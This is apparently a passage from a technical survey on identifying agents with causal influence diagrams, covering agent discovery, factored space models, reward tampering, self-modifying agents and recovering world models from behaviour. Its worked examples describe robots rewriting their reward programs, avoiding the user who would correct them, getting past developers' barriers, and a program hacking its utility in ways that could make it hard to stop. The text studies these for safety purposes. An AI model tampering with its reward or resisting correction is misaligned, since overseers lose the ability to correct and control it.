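The paper's example has three variables: a blueprint B, the thermometer T that a workshop builds from it, and C, whether the thermometer's readings are correct. Suppose the blueprint carries either code 1 or code 2. The workshop builds a Celsius thermometer for code 1 and a Fahrenheit one for code 2, and a reading is correct if it is in the scale customers use. Customers use Celsius, so the designer writes code 1.

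| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| T and C | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| B and T | Blueprint | Thermometer |

With all three variables present, the designer would switch to code 2 if customers changed to Fahrenheit or if the workshop swapped the meanings of the codes. The workshop's convention matters to the designer only because it affects whether the readings are correct. If customers could read either scale, the designer would stop responding to the convention, so T is a chance node.

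Without the blueprint, the mechanism of T becomes the proportion of thermometers made in each scale, rather than the workshop's convention. This proportion changes from all Celsius to all Fahrenheit when the customers change, so the algorithms label the thermometer as a decision. The label is reasonable, since someone did decide to produce that kind of thermometer.

Without C, the designer still responds to the workshop's convention, but the diagram doesn't show why a Celsius thermometer is worth having. The algorithms therefore label it as something the designer wants for its own sake. If customers then changed to Fahrenheit, the designer would seem to have a new goal, even though the aim would still be to produce correct readings.

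The dirt on the cleaning robot's floor can be a chance node, a decision or a utility, depending on which variables the modeller includes. In the original diagram, D → S → O → U, it is a chance node. If the modeller leaves out the robot's decision, the dirt becomes a decision, because the amount of dirt responds to the reward program. If the modeller keeps only the decision and the dirt, the dirt becomes the utility. A developer who saw only this last diagram would conclude that the robot's goal is a clean floor, and would have no reason to expect the robot to cover the camera.

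Whether the algorithms find an agent can depend on the choice of variables. In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Kenton expected agency to still be present when the variables are made coarser, but this isn't true for every choice of variables. Suppose the modeller keeps only the robot's decision and the noise the robot makes, which doesn't affect its reward. The robot doesn't change its decision when its brush gets noisier or quieter, so the algorithms find no agent.

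### Variables that an experimenter can test

According to *Discovering Agents*, variables should represent things that matter, either because an agent might use them as a means or because they are valuable in themselves. It should also be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism.

These requirements can conflict. The paper gives a user's preferences as an example of a variable that matters in a recommender system. But a company can't simply set someone's preferences, and setting the mechanism by which posts change them would be even harder. If nobody can say what setting a variable would involve, an arrow into or out of it has no definite meaning.

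A variable's possible values should also be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so that the variable always has exactly one of them. If the workshop sometimes forgets to print a scale on a thermometer, "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit" are not exhaustive. A thermometer can use Celsius and also be made of glass, so "Celsius" and "made of glass" are not mutually exclusive.

Finally, variables should be logically independent, meaning that no value of one variable rules out a value of another by definition. "Whether the floor is dirty" and "the area of dirt in square metres" are not, because a clean floor can't have two square metres of dirt on it. Leave-one-out discovery requires the experimenter to set variables in every combination, and no experiment could produce that one.

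### Two agents and one number of bicycles

In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utilities break the rule of logical independence, because if there are three bicycles, the first agent's utility is 3 and the second's has to be −3.

Having three bicycles in the world is what it means for the first agent's utility to be 3. The bicycles don't cause that utility in the way that dirt causes a dark patch in an image. Jørgensen and colleagues call the relationship constitutive rather than causal, so an arrow from the number of bicycles to either utility would misdescribe it.

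The cleaning robot's reward doesn't have this problem, because it is a number that a program writes into a computer's memory. A technician could overwrite it while the floor stayed dirty, so the arrow from the image to the reward is causal. A utility can therefore have its own node if it is a physical signal, but not if it only describes what an agent wants.

Jørgensen and colleagues solve this by keeping one node for the number of bicycles, n, and representing the utilities as two functions of it, n and −n. The graph then contains only nodes that an experimenter can set, but it no longer shows what any agent wants. The analyst has to propose a utility function and test whether the agent's responses fit it, and several functions may fit equally well. For example, an agent with utility 2n would make the same choices as one with utility n.

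### Factored space models

Logical links cause trouble for causal graphs even when there are no agents. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an average. Suppose X is the pair of temperatures in two rooms, Y is their average, and Z is a display that shows the average with a small random error.

Once we know the average, learning the separate temperatures doesn't help us predict the display any better. The reverse is also true, because we can calculate the average from the separate temperatures. Yet the display clearly depends on the temperatures.

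No causal graph of these three variables can represent all of these facts. Analysts read independence from a graph with a rule called d-separation, which checks whether the known variables block every route between two others. In the natural graph, X → Y → Z, an arrow joins the average to the display, so they count as dependent under this rule even when we know both temperatures. Other graphs fail too, because under d-separation, if Y blocks X from Z and X blocks Y from Z, then Z must be independent of X and Y together, which is false here.

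When *Discovering Agents* translates a game graph into a mechanised one, it uses the same rule to work out which mechanisms matter to a decision. If a diagram includes both quantities and their averages or totals, the rule can indicate dependences that don't exist.

A factored space model starts with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors, instead of a list of variables joined by arrows. Every variable is a function of the factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. For example, suppose a town starts with ten bicycles, a factory adds F, thieves remove G, and the council publishes a count with an error H. If F, G and H are the factors, the history of the true number of bicycles is {F, G}, and the history of the published count is {F, G, H}.

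| Variable | Formula | History |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles made | F | F |
| Bicycles in the town, N | 10 + F − G | F and G |
| Utility of the agent who wants more | N | F and G |
| Utility of the agent who wants fewer | −N | F and G |
| Published count | N + H | F, G and H |

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes strictly before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. The number of bicycles therefore comes before the published count, but neither before nor after the two utilities. The model can include both utilities without representing them as separately caused.

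Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. This excludes independence that holds only for particular probabilities. If someone tosses two fair coins, the result of the first is statistically independent of whether the coins match. But if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the chance of a match is 0.51 when the first coin is heads and 0.49 when it is tails. The two variables are not structurally independent even when the coins are fair, because both of their histories include the first coin.

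Learning something can also enlarge a history. The two coins have separate histories at first, but once we know that they match, the result of one determines the result of the other. Each coin's history then includes both factors.

Any causal graph over variables with finitely many values can be converted into a factored space model that keeps its independences and its order of causes. The reverse isn't always possible, so factored space models are more expressive. They can also include detailed and summary variables in one model, whereas causal abstraction needs two models and a translation between them.

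But the format still leaves the modeller a choice. Every probability distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, in which all variables that can vary have the same history and none comes before another, and it may have many other models. The definitions also don't mark anything as a decision or a utility. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest moving their theory of collective agency into a framework of this kind in future work.

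### A robot with no node of its own

The examples so far begin with convenient variables, such as "what the robot does". Suppose instead that a camera above the room divides the floor into nine squares and records whether each contains the robot. The robot moves between squares, so none of the nine variables corresponds to it.

If the designers changed the reward program, the robot would learn a different route, and the pattern of arrivals would change in every square along the old and new routes. The discovery algorithms might then label many or even all of the squares as decisions. A reader would learn that there was an agent somewhere in the room, but not that it was one robot moving around.

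The useful variable, "where the robot goes next", is a function of the squares. Factored space models allow such functions, but nine yes-or-no squares have 2^9 = 512 possible states. There are therefore 2^512 yes-or-no functions of the squares, most of which don't describe anything that anyone would want to name.

The analyst also has to be able to intervene on the chosen function. Setting "the robot goes left" must correspond to something a person can do in the room, and different ways of doing it should have the same effects. Pushing the robot left and sending it a command to go left might have different effects, for example if the push set off its collision sensor. A method that finds agents among well-chosen variables therefore does not solve the problem of finding those variables in raw data.

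### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

Even with good variables, the analyst has to decide which features to treat as object-level variables and which as mechanisms. *Discovering Agents* illustrates the consequences with a thermostat. Suppose it turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20 °C, and someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room. At 15 °C the thermostat turns the unit on and leaves it on while the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt to the change in what its action does, so by the paper's definition it isn't an agent.

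If the designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built a thermostat that turned it on above 20 °C. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination is an agent.

The paper applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A policy is usually frozen after training, so it doesn't change if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment, however, would have produced a different policy. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally doesn't.

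Under the definition, even the rock in the pipe can count as part of an agent. If a plumber had picked the rock to block the pipe, the plumber would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe.

*Discovering Agents* concedes that considering a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but regards it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. One drawback of including the design process in the agent is that most people think of an agent as a physical object. A thermostat and its design process are spread over several years and many people, and nobody can switch them off as a unit.

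In a safety analysis, the right choice of variables depends on the question. A developer who has added a barrier around a deployed robot needs to know whether the robot will find a way past it without further training, so the relevant system is the frozen policy. If the developer plans to keep the barrier in place during the next round of training, the relevant system is the training process, which may well produce a robot that gets past.

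### Is a reflex a policy?

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, objected in the discussion of *Discovering Agents* that a physical system doesn't come divided into object-level and mechanism variables. He agreed that the definition works well once someone has made the division. But to make that division, an analyst has to know what counts as a policy, and whether the things that shape the policy represent the agent's influence on the world.

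The second requirement arises because an action can't retroactively change the policy that produced it. The policy must instead be shaped by something that represents the action's effects, such as a memory of what similar actions did. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. If it does, he asked, how accurate must the ant's belief about the coming battle be? He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition "serves to crystallise how hard it is to identify agents".

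Everitt agreed that the theory relies on the division between object-level variables and mechanisms, but replied that repeated games offer a natural way to make it. As in the bandit example, variables that take a new value in each round are object-level and those that persist between rounds are mechanisms, so the analyst needs to know only what happens in each round.

Everitt said the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. In his view, both the reflex and the ant inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers.

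This answer is consistent with the definition, but it makes inherited agency very common. Many flowers would have different colours if insects saw differently, so a flower's colour would also be a decision by evolution. The answer also doesn't help determine whether a person can learn to keep a hand on a hot plate, because the reflex won't evolve during the experiment.

Everitt suggested that a further category, "proper agents", would help. These are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. He called his thoughts on this half-developed.

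### A fixed model that adapts

Some systems with frozen policies respond to their surroundings. Suppose a trained mouse can see the cheese and always heads towards it. When the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse goes right 10 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. Its policy stays the same, although the change in its behaviour could be mistaken for adaptation.

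The full set of experiments leads to a different result. When the ice is so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it chose three times out of four, the mouse still heads towards the cheese and gets it only a quarter of the time. On the conveyor belt, it also heads towards the cheese, although its choice has no effect. The response to the cheese therefore fails the second condition for a terminal arrow, and the algorithms don't label the mouse's choice as a decision. If the diagram has a node for what the mouse sees, the decision rule "go towards the cheese" doesn't change.

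A language model with fixed weights is a harder case. Suppose such a model controls a character in a simulated world, and someone weakens gravity. The model infers from its observations why the character now jumps too far, and starts making smaller jumps. It has adapted to a change in what its actions do without being retrained. Whether it counts as an agent depends on what the analyst treats as one round of the game.

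| One round | The model's policy | Does the policy change with gravity? |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | The fixed rule that turns everything seen so far in the session into the next action | No |
| A single jump | How hard the model now jumps, given what it has already seen | Yes |

If a round is a session, the model resembles the thermostat, and only the model together with its training can be an agent. If a round is a jump instead, the same model with the same weights can be an agent by itself, because what it has learned during the session is part of the mechanism.

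Everitt's reply about repeated games settles the division once the analyst has chosen what counts as a round. The choice is easy in a gridworld, because the experimenter puts the mouse back in the middle square each time. An AI system that works on one task for days, keeping notes as it goes, has no obvious starting point. The idea of a proper agent is a reason to choose the shorter round, because the test is whether the system can adapt without going back to the process that made it. The developer's question about a barrier around a deployed system is another reason, if the system can learn about the barrier while it works.

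### Agency relative to a frame

*Discovering Agents* accepts that its labels are relative to the chosen variables, and calls that choice a frame. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the claim to agency as a whole. They use a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that, for each condition, an observer has to make a separate choice before deciding whether a system meets it.

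The boundary of an agent can be drawn in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick held by a person may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program that uses a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can differ between the two. Cartesian frames represent this choice as one between matrices.

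Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* to decide whether a system is the source of its own actions. They claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. The set consisting of the robot's decision and its noise reveals no agent, although few modellers would choose that set to study what the robot wants.

Goals are a problem because an observer can find one for anything. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones, such as a preference for goals that are simple or that help predict what the system will do.

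Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count as adaptation. A mouse that heads towards visible cheese is adaptive if any change in its movements counts, but not if the rule it follows has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't yet have a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which is stronger than their examples justify. The examples show that an observer has to choose, but some choices suit a given purpose better than others.

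A variable's label can depend on which other variables are in the diagram and still be accurate. A passenger on a moving train has a speed of zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct because there is a rule for converting one to the other. The labels in the thermometer diagrams are accurate in the same way, because someone who knows which variable is missing can predict which of its neighbours will take over its label. The diagrams also give the same prediction for every experiment that more than one of them can describe. For example, if customers change to Fahrenheit, both diagrams that include the correctness of readings predict that the workshop will start to produce Fahrenheit thermometers.

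There is no such rule for the other choices. Nobody has shown how to convert a verdict about single jumps into one about whole sessions, or a verdict about a policy into one about its training. Saying only that a system "is not an agent" can therefore mislead, because a reader may apply the verdict to a longer period or a different kind of change than the analyst had in mind. Analysts can prevent this by stating, along with the verdict, which variables they included, what could adapt, to which changes and over how long.

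Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, a homeowner who has just installed the cooling unit should treat the thermostat as a simple switch, because someone who treated it as an agent that aims to keep the room at 20 °C would wrongly predict that it turns the unit off. A supplier who wants to know what thermostats the factory will make for cooling units next year should include the designers in the frame.

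## Agents that rewrite their own policy or goal

A frozen policy changes only if its developers retrain it, but a system that can edit its own files could change its policy, or the program that computes its reward, through an ordinary action. An influence diagram can represent a change of goal if the modeller gives the goal its own node. An action that changes the rule the agent uses to choose later actions is much harder to represent.

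### The reward program as a variable

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) splits the reward into a fixed formula and a set of parameters that determine what the formula rewards. The reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the set of parameters. Each Θₜ is a chance node that can be changed by a user's update or by the agent's own action.

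In the cleaning robot's mechanised graph, the reward program was the mechanism Ũ. Making its parameters a chance node turns this mechanism into an object-level variable, so the graph can have an arrow to it from an action taken during a run.

A standard agent maximises the total reward it receives, so it may gain by changing the parameters, through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Its designers would prefer it to increase its reward through the state, A₁ → S₂ → R₂. To tell the two paths apart, they have to specify which part of the world counts as the reward program and which changes to it they accept.

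Suppose the robot first decides whether to rewrite its reward program and then decides whether to clean the floor. Cleaning always works. The old program gives a reward of 5 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, while the new program would give 10 for a dirty floor and 0 for a clean one. If the robot leaves the program alone, it will clean and receive 5. If it rewrites the program, it will leave the floor dirty, which is worth 0 by the old program and 10 by the new one.

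With later evaluation, the robot scores the result by whichever program is running at the time. Rewriting the program scores 10 and leaving it alone scores 5, so the robot rewrites it. With current evaluation, the robot scores the result by the program it has when it makes the first decision. Rewriting then scores 0 and leaving the program alone still scores 5, so the robot leaves it alone. In the diagrams, the arrow into the reward comes from Θ₂, which the robot can change, with later evaluation, and from Θ₁, which was in place before the robot acted, with current evaluation.

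Everitt and colleagues trace current evaluation to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed it for the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its present utility function.

### Who makes the later choice?

Under current evaluation, what the robot does also depends on what it assumes about its second action. It can anticipate that it will pursue the new goal if it is rewritten, or it can plan as if it will still pursue the old one. Everitt and colleagues call these designs "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for the time-inconsistency that results when an agent's goal changes.

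| Design | Program that scores the second action | Program the second action is expected to serve | Value of leaving the program alone | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever is running | Whichever is running | 5 | 10 |
| TI-considering | Old | Whichever is running | 5 | 0 |
| TI-ignoring | Old | Old | 5 | 5 |

In the diagram of the TI-considering design, the second action belongs to a different agent. A path runs from A₁ through Θ₂ to the second agent's action, then through the floor to the first agent's reward. The first agent therefore has a reason to keep Θ₂ as it is. In the diagram of the TI-ignoring design, one agent makes both choices without looking at Θ₂, so no path runs through Θ₂ to the reward.

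A modeller could easily draw an intermediate diagram in which one agent makes both choices. It would have an information link from Θ₂ to the second choice, because the later robot will know its own program. The best policy in this diagram is to clean regardless of what the program says, so once again rewriting it seems harmless. This repeats the mistake of drawing the motor fault as information. A real robot can't ignore its new goal, so the first robot doesn't freely choose the second action.

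The modeller can instead draw the second action as a chance node with a fixed equation, such as "clean under the old program and do nothing under the new one". This is better if the change leaves nothing that pursues a goal, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. But the fixed equation gives the wrong answer if the successor would adapt. If the new program gave 12 for a clean floor and 10 for a dirty one, the successor would clean. Drawing the second action as another agent's decision accounts for this, but the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive then no longer applies.

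### What the theorems guarantee

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already compared similar designs without diagrams. In their model, every action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They assume that the agent can make any such change at any time, because a safety result for this agent also covers less capable agents.

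They call an agent "hedonistic" if it evaluates future outcomes with the utility function it will have then. Their example is a chess program that enters its moves as text and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. If each step's utility is at most 1 and the agent discounts the future by 0.9 per step, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The command guarantees this total, so the agent no longer needs to play well to reach it. At worst, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its reward, which could make it hard to stop.

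An "ignorant" agent, like the TI-ignoring robot, uses its current utility function but expects to keep following its current policy. It is therefore indifferent to changing itself and might do so by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function but correctly predicts what its changed self will do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. This holds because, at each step, a successor that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected utility, so an optimal agent wouldn't choose it.

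*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem does not require this condition. The agent may make changes that gain it nothing, but these will be harmless by its original standard.

The same property is a disadvantage if the original goal is wrong. A realistic agent resists correction, and one designed to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning. In their later paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the user wants diamonds but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can change the program by visiting certain tiles, and passing the user corrects the program.

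- The standard agent changes the program to reward both, and collects both.
- The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- The TI-ignoring agent leaves the tiles alone but doesn't avoid the user, so it collects diamonds as intended.

Everitt and colleagues derived these results from the designs and left experimental tests for later. They conclude that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward program from accidents or to let the user change it. A small side benefit can also end the TI-ignoring agent's indifference to rewriting the program. If rewriting it cleared some dust, worth 0.1 by the old program, the cleaning robot would value rewriting at 5.1 and not rewriting at 5, so it would rewrite the program.

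In another design, the agent treats the parameters the user intended as fixed but unknown, and the user's updates as evidence about them. It then can't gain by changing its goal, but it can gain by getting better evidence, and it might do so in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user. It might also dismiss a correct update if its designers misdescribed how updates relate to what the user wants. The agent could still rewrite its learning program, so Everitt and colleagues recommend current evaluation for that program too.

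### When the guarantees fail

The guarantees for current evaluation depend on arrows being absent from the diagram. The reward program must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose each of the two robots at the charger can read the other's program, and one of them shares only with a robot whose program makes it share. If the other robot keeps its hogging program, it gets 1, because both hog. If it rewrites itself to share, it gets 3, even as scored by its old program, so current evaluation favours rewriting. The TI-considering design also requires that the reward program carry no information about what will happen next, because otherwise the agent might change the program to learn from the user's reaction.

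The modeller also needs a node for every part of the agent that affects how it evaluates results. Some proposed reward programs take the agent's beliefs as input instead of a camera image. Suppose an agent stores its beliefs as the pair (0.9, 0.1). Under one predictive model, this pair could mean that the floor is probably clean, and under another that it is probably dirty. If the agent changed its predictive model, the same reward program would encourage the opposite behaviour. A diagram with a node for the reward program but none for the predictive model would not show this effect.

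The 2016 theorem also assumes that the agent knows the effects of each change and chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) applies the same model to agents whose rationality is limited. Mistakes matter more when the robot rewrites its own program, because it could learn from an ordinary mistake but its successor has no reason to undo the rewrite. If the robot wrongly estimates that its successor's behaviour will be worth 6 as scored by the old program, it will rewrite the program and lose 5 in every later run.

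Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder version, in which an agent creates a successor more intelligent than itself. Suppose a rewrite would make the robot a better cleaner, worth 8 by the old program, but could also corrupt its goal, making the result worth 0. The rewrite is worthwhile if the probability of keeping the goal is above 5/8. We can use a diagram for this calculation once someone supplies the probability, but it is an open problem how an agent can come to trust reasoning more powerful than its own.

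### An arrow from an action to a mechanism

Now suppose the robot edits its decision rule directly, replacing "clean" with "do nothing". Let Ã₂ be the rule for its second action. The diagram shows this edit as an arrow from A₁, an object-level variable, to Ã₂, a mechanism.

*Discovering Agents* doesn't allow such an arrow in a mechanised graph. An experimenter could find it by forcing the robot to make the edit in some runs but not in others, with everything else fixed, and comparing the later rules. The discovery algorithm would report an error and stop before labelling any decisions or utilities. An edit to the reward program would cause the same error if the modeller had kept that program as the mechanism Ũ. An error is better than a wrong diagram, but, as with the covered camera, the experimenter discovers the problem only by trying the action that causes it.

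The restriction separates changes that agents can adapt to from changes made after their policies are in place. If the first action can change a later rule, the separation fails, because forcing that action also changes the policy.

The bandit derivation begins with arrows of this kind and removes them by assuming that learning has converged. That assumption is reasonable for a player that tracks the average payout of each arm, where every payout is 0 or 1, because after 10,000 pulls of an arm, one more result changes its average by less than 0.0001. But an edit in the same round can replace the whole policy.

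Waiting for the policy to settle again wouldn't solve the problem, because the experimenter would then be measuring the successor. Suppose the chess program has set its utility permanently to 1 and doesn't care whether it survives. All moves are then equally good to it, so if it breaks ties by a fixed preference, it won't respond to any change in the rules or rewards. The algorithm would find no agent, although the original program made the edit because of the edit's effect on utility.

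### Leventov's objection

Leventov argues that *Discovering Agents* treats mechanisms as if they change too slowly to matter within a single interaction. He considers this a dangerous assumption for agents that can reflect on their policies, because such agents may switch policy after a single event. Other agents may know this and take it into account when they choose their actions.

Suppose the two robots at the charger meet every day for ten days. Robot B shares until robot A hogs the charger once, and from the next day on B hogs it too. A diagram of one day, in which B follows its usual rule of sharing, shows that A gets 4 by hogging and 3 by sharing. Over the ten days, however, A gets 4 + 9 × 1 = 13 by hogging every day and 10 × 3 = 30 by always sharing. To predict what a far-sighted A will do, the one-day diagram would need an arrow from A's action to B's rule.

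One answer is to treat all ten days as a single round. B's rule is then "share until A hogs, then hog", which never changes, so the forbidden arrow disappears. Everitt and colleagues (2016) treat learning algorithms the same way. Q-learning chooses different actions as it learns, but it follows one policy that maps its whole history to an action, so they don't count its learning as self-modification.

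This works for B because the original program remains in control throughout, but it doesn't work for the robot that rewrites its reward program. If one policy covers both of that robot's actions, the available policies include "rewrite the program, then clean anyway", which is worth 5 by the old program. The robot can't carry out this plan, because after the rewrite its successor will choose to leave the floor dirty. A longer round can represent a change of behaviour that an agent can plan in advance, but it misrepresents a change that takes the later choice away from the original agent. Leventov's objection applies to both kinds of change, so lengthening the round resolves it only for the first.

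### Repairing the diagram

The modeller can unroll the diagram over time, giving each step its own action and rule. The chain A₁ → Ã₂ → A₂ contains no loop, so it is a valid causal graph and can show that an edit changes later behaviour. But it isn't a mechanised graph as *Discovering Agents* defines one, so the theorems about finding agents don't apply.

Unrolled diagrams can also become very large. Suppose that at each step the robot makes one yes-or-no observation and has two actions in the world. It has 2² = 4 possible policies for the last step. One step earlier, it also chooses which of these four to use next, so it has 2 × 4 = 8 combined actions and 8² = 64 policies. The step before that has 128² = 16,384 policies, and the one before that has more than a billion.

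Everitt and colleagues prove that if the process has no last step, there are always more policies than an agent could choose between, because each policy must also specify which policy to choose next. They therefore give names to some policies, such as those a computer program can express, and let the agent choose only from these.

A second repair is to turn the later rule into an object-level variable P₂, such as the contents of a file. The arrow from A₁ to P₂ is then ordinary, and the graph can pass the algorithm's check. However, A₂ loses its label as a decision, because its equation is now "follow the instructions in the file", which never changes. The label may move to the robot's first action if that action writes the file, or to P₂ if training can still shape its contents. The resulting graph accurately describes a system that carries out stored instructions, but it doesn't identify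 an agent at A₂.

The modeller could also draw a new diagram after each change. For the robot with two reward programs, the first diagram would show that cleaning earns 5, and the second that leaving the floor dirty earns 10. Each would be correct for its own period, and would be enough if the modeller only wanted to know what the robot would do next. But neither includes the choice to rewrite the program, so neither can be used to predict whether the robot will rewrite it. The modeller also has to notice each change before drawing a new diagram, which may be difficult if the system edits itself without leaving a record.

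## What can be read off a trained system

A modeller who missed a change in a system, or never saw how its designers built it, can still experiment on the finished system. Its behaviour contains evidence about how its environment works and what it is trying to achieve. Recent theorems show that anyone who can test a capable enough agent thoroughly can learn the structure of its environment. The agent's goal is harder to recover, and these methods don't find the boundary between the agent and its environment at all.

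### Watching an agent adapt to known changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision in a CID. An experimenter intervenes on the environment's variables, tells the agent what has changed, and records the policy it adopts. The agent can be a frozen policy, as long as it takes the description of the change as an input.

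Each intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or by swapping yes and no. The experimenter can therefore carry it out without knowing the graph. They can also choose between interventions at random, with probabilities that the agent knows.

The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. For almost all CIDs, if the regret is zero after every such change, the agent's policies determine the graph and probabilities of all variables that affect utility. The exceptions depend on coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely another one varies but never changes the expected utility.

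To see how the extraction works, suppose a monitor must decide whether to alert a homeowner that the floor is dirty, but can't see the floor. It scores 1 for sending an alert when the floor is dirty or staying silent when it is clean, and 0 otherwise. The experimenter wants to know whether the dog affects the dirt. In fact, the floor is dirty with probability 0.7 when the dog is in and 0.2 when it is out.

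1. The experimenter lets the dog in. Dirt is now more likely than not, so the monitor sends an alert.
2. The experimenter finds a change that makes silence the better choice, such as scrubbing the floor clean.
3. They combine the two. With probability q they only let the dog in, and otherwise they scrub the floor. The monitor knows q but not which of the two happened.
4. They vary q and find that the monitor starts sending alerts when q passes 0.714. At that point it must be indifferent, so the chance of dirt is 0.5. The chance of dirt with the dog in is therefore 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.7.

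With the dog out, the monitor stays silent, so the experimenter combines this change with dirtying the floor. The monitor switches at q = 0.625, which gives a probability of 0.2. Changing where the dog is changes the dirt, so the graph has a path from dog to dirt. It can't also have a path from dirt to dog, because causal graphs contain no loops.

In a third test, the experimenter leaves the dog alone and finds that the overall probability of dirt is 0.4. The dog must then be in 40 per cent of the time, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. The experimenter has learned all this from one yes-or-no choice, without looking at the dog or the floor.

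The estimate is less precise if the monitor has some regret. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, the monitor might switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75, and the estimate of 0.7 could instead be between 0.67 and 0.74. Richens and Everitt prove that such errors grow in proportion to the regret when it is small. Their procedure for imperfect agents can miss weak arrows but never adds false ones.

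One test of the method used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two yes-or-no variables joined by an arrow. When the regret bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the correct structure about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents were simulated by a program that worked out the better decision and chose at random whenever the worse one was within the regret bound, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform on a trained network.

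The proof also excludes the cleaning robot, because it covers only decisions that don't affect the other causes of utility, and the robot's cleaning, unlike the monitor's alert, changes the floor. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists recovering world models from behaviour in small influence diagrams as an open problem. It suggests measuring how the extraction degrades when an experimenter has to estimate the switching points from samples.

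The regret bound is also difficult to check directly, because the experimenter would need to know the best achievable utility after every change. Calculating this normally requires the model they are trying to recover.

### Asking an agent to choose between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that act on their environment repeatedly. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

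The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

An experimenter can find out how often the robot's cleaning works by giving it an either-or goal about ten attempts, each on a newly dirtied floor. The robot meets the goal if it turns left first and then succeeds in at most k attempts, or if it turns right first and then succeeds in more than k. It can't control its luck, so its first turn shows which result it treats as more likely.

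Suppose cleaning works with probability 0.8. In ten attempts, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32, and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A perfect robot therefore turns right when k is 7 and left when k is 8. The algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point and divides the result by the number of attempts, which gives 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 80 and the estimate is 0.795.

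Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, the error is at most 0.08 if the agent always does as well as the best possible agent on goals of depth 51. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.75 if its goals have depth 201. Even an agent that often fails at long tasks therefore reveals a good deal about its environment.

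An agent that can only pursue goals one step ahead needs to know which action is most likely to reach each goal, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals is compatible with any value of a given transition probability, so we can't infer that probability from the policy.

They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and measured the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

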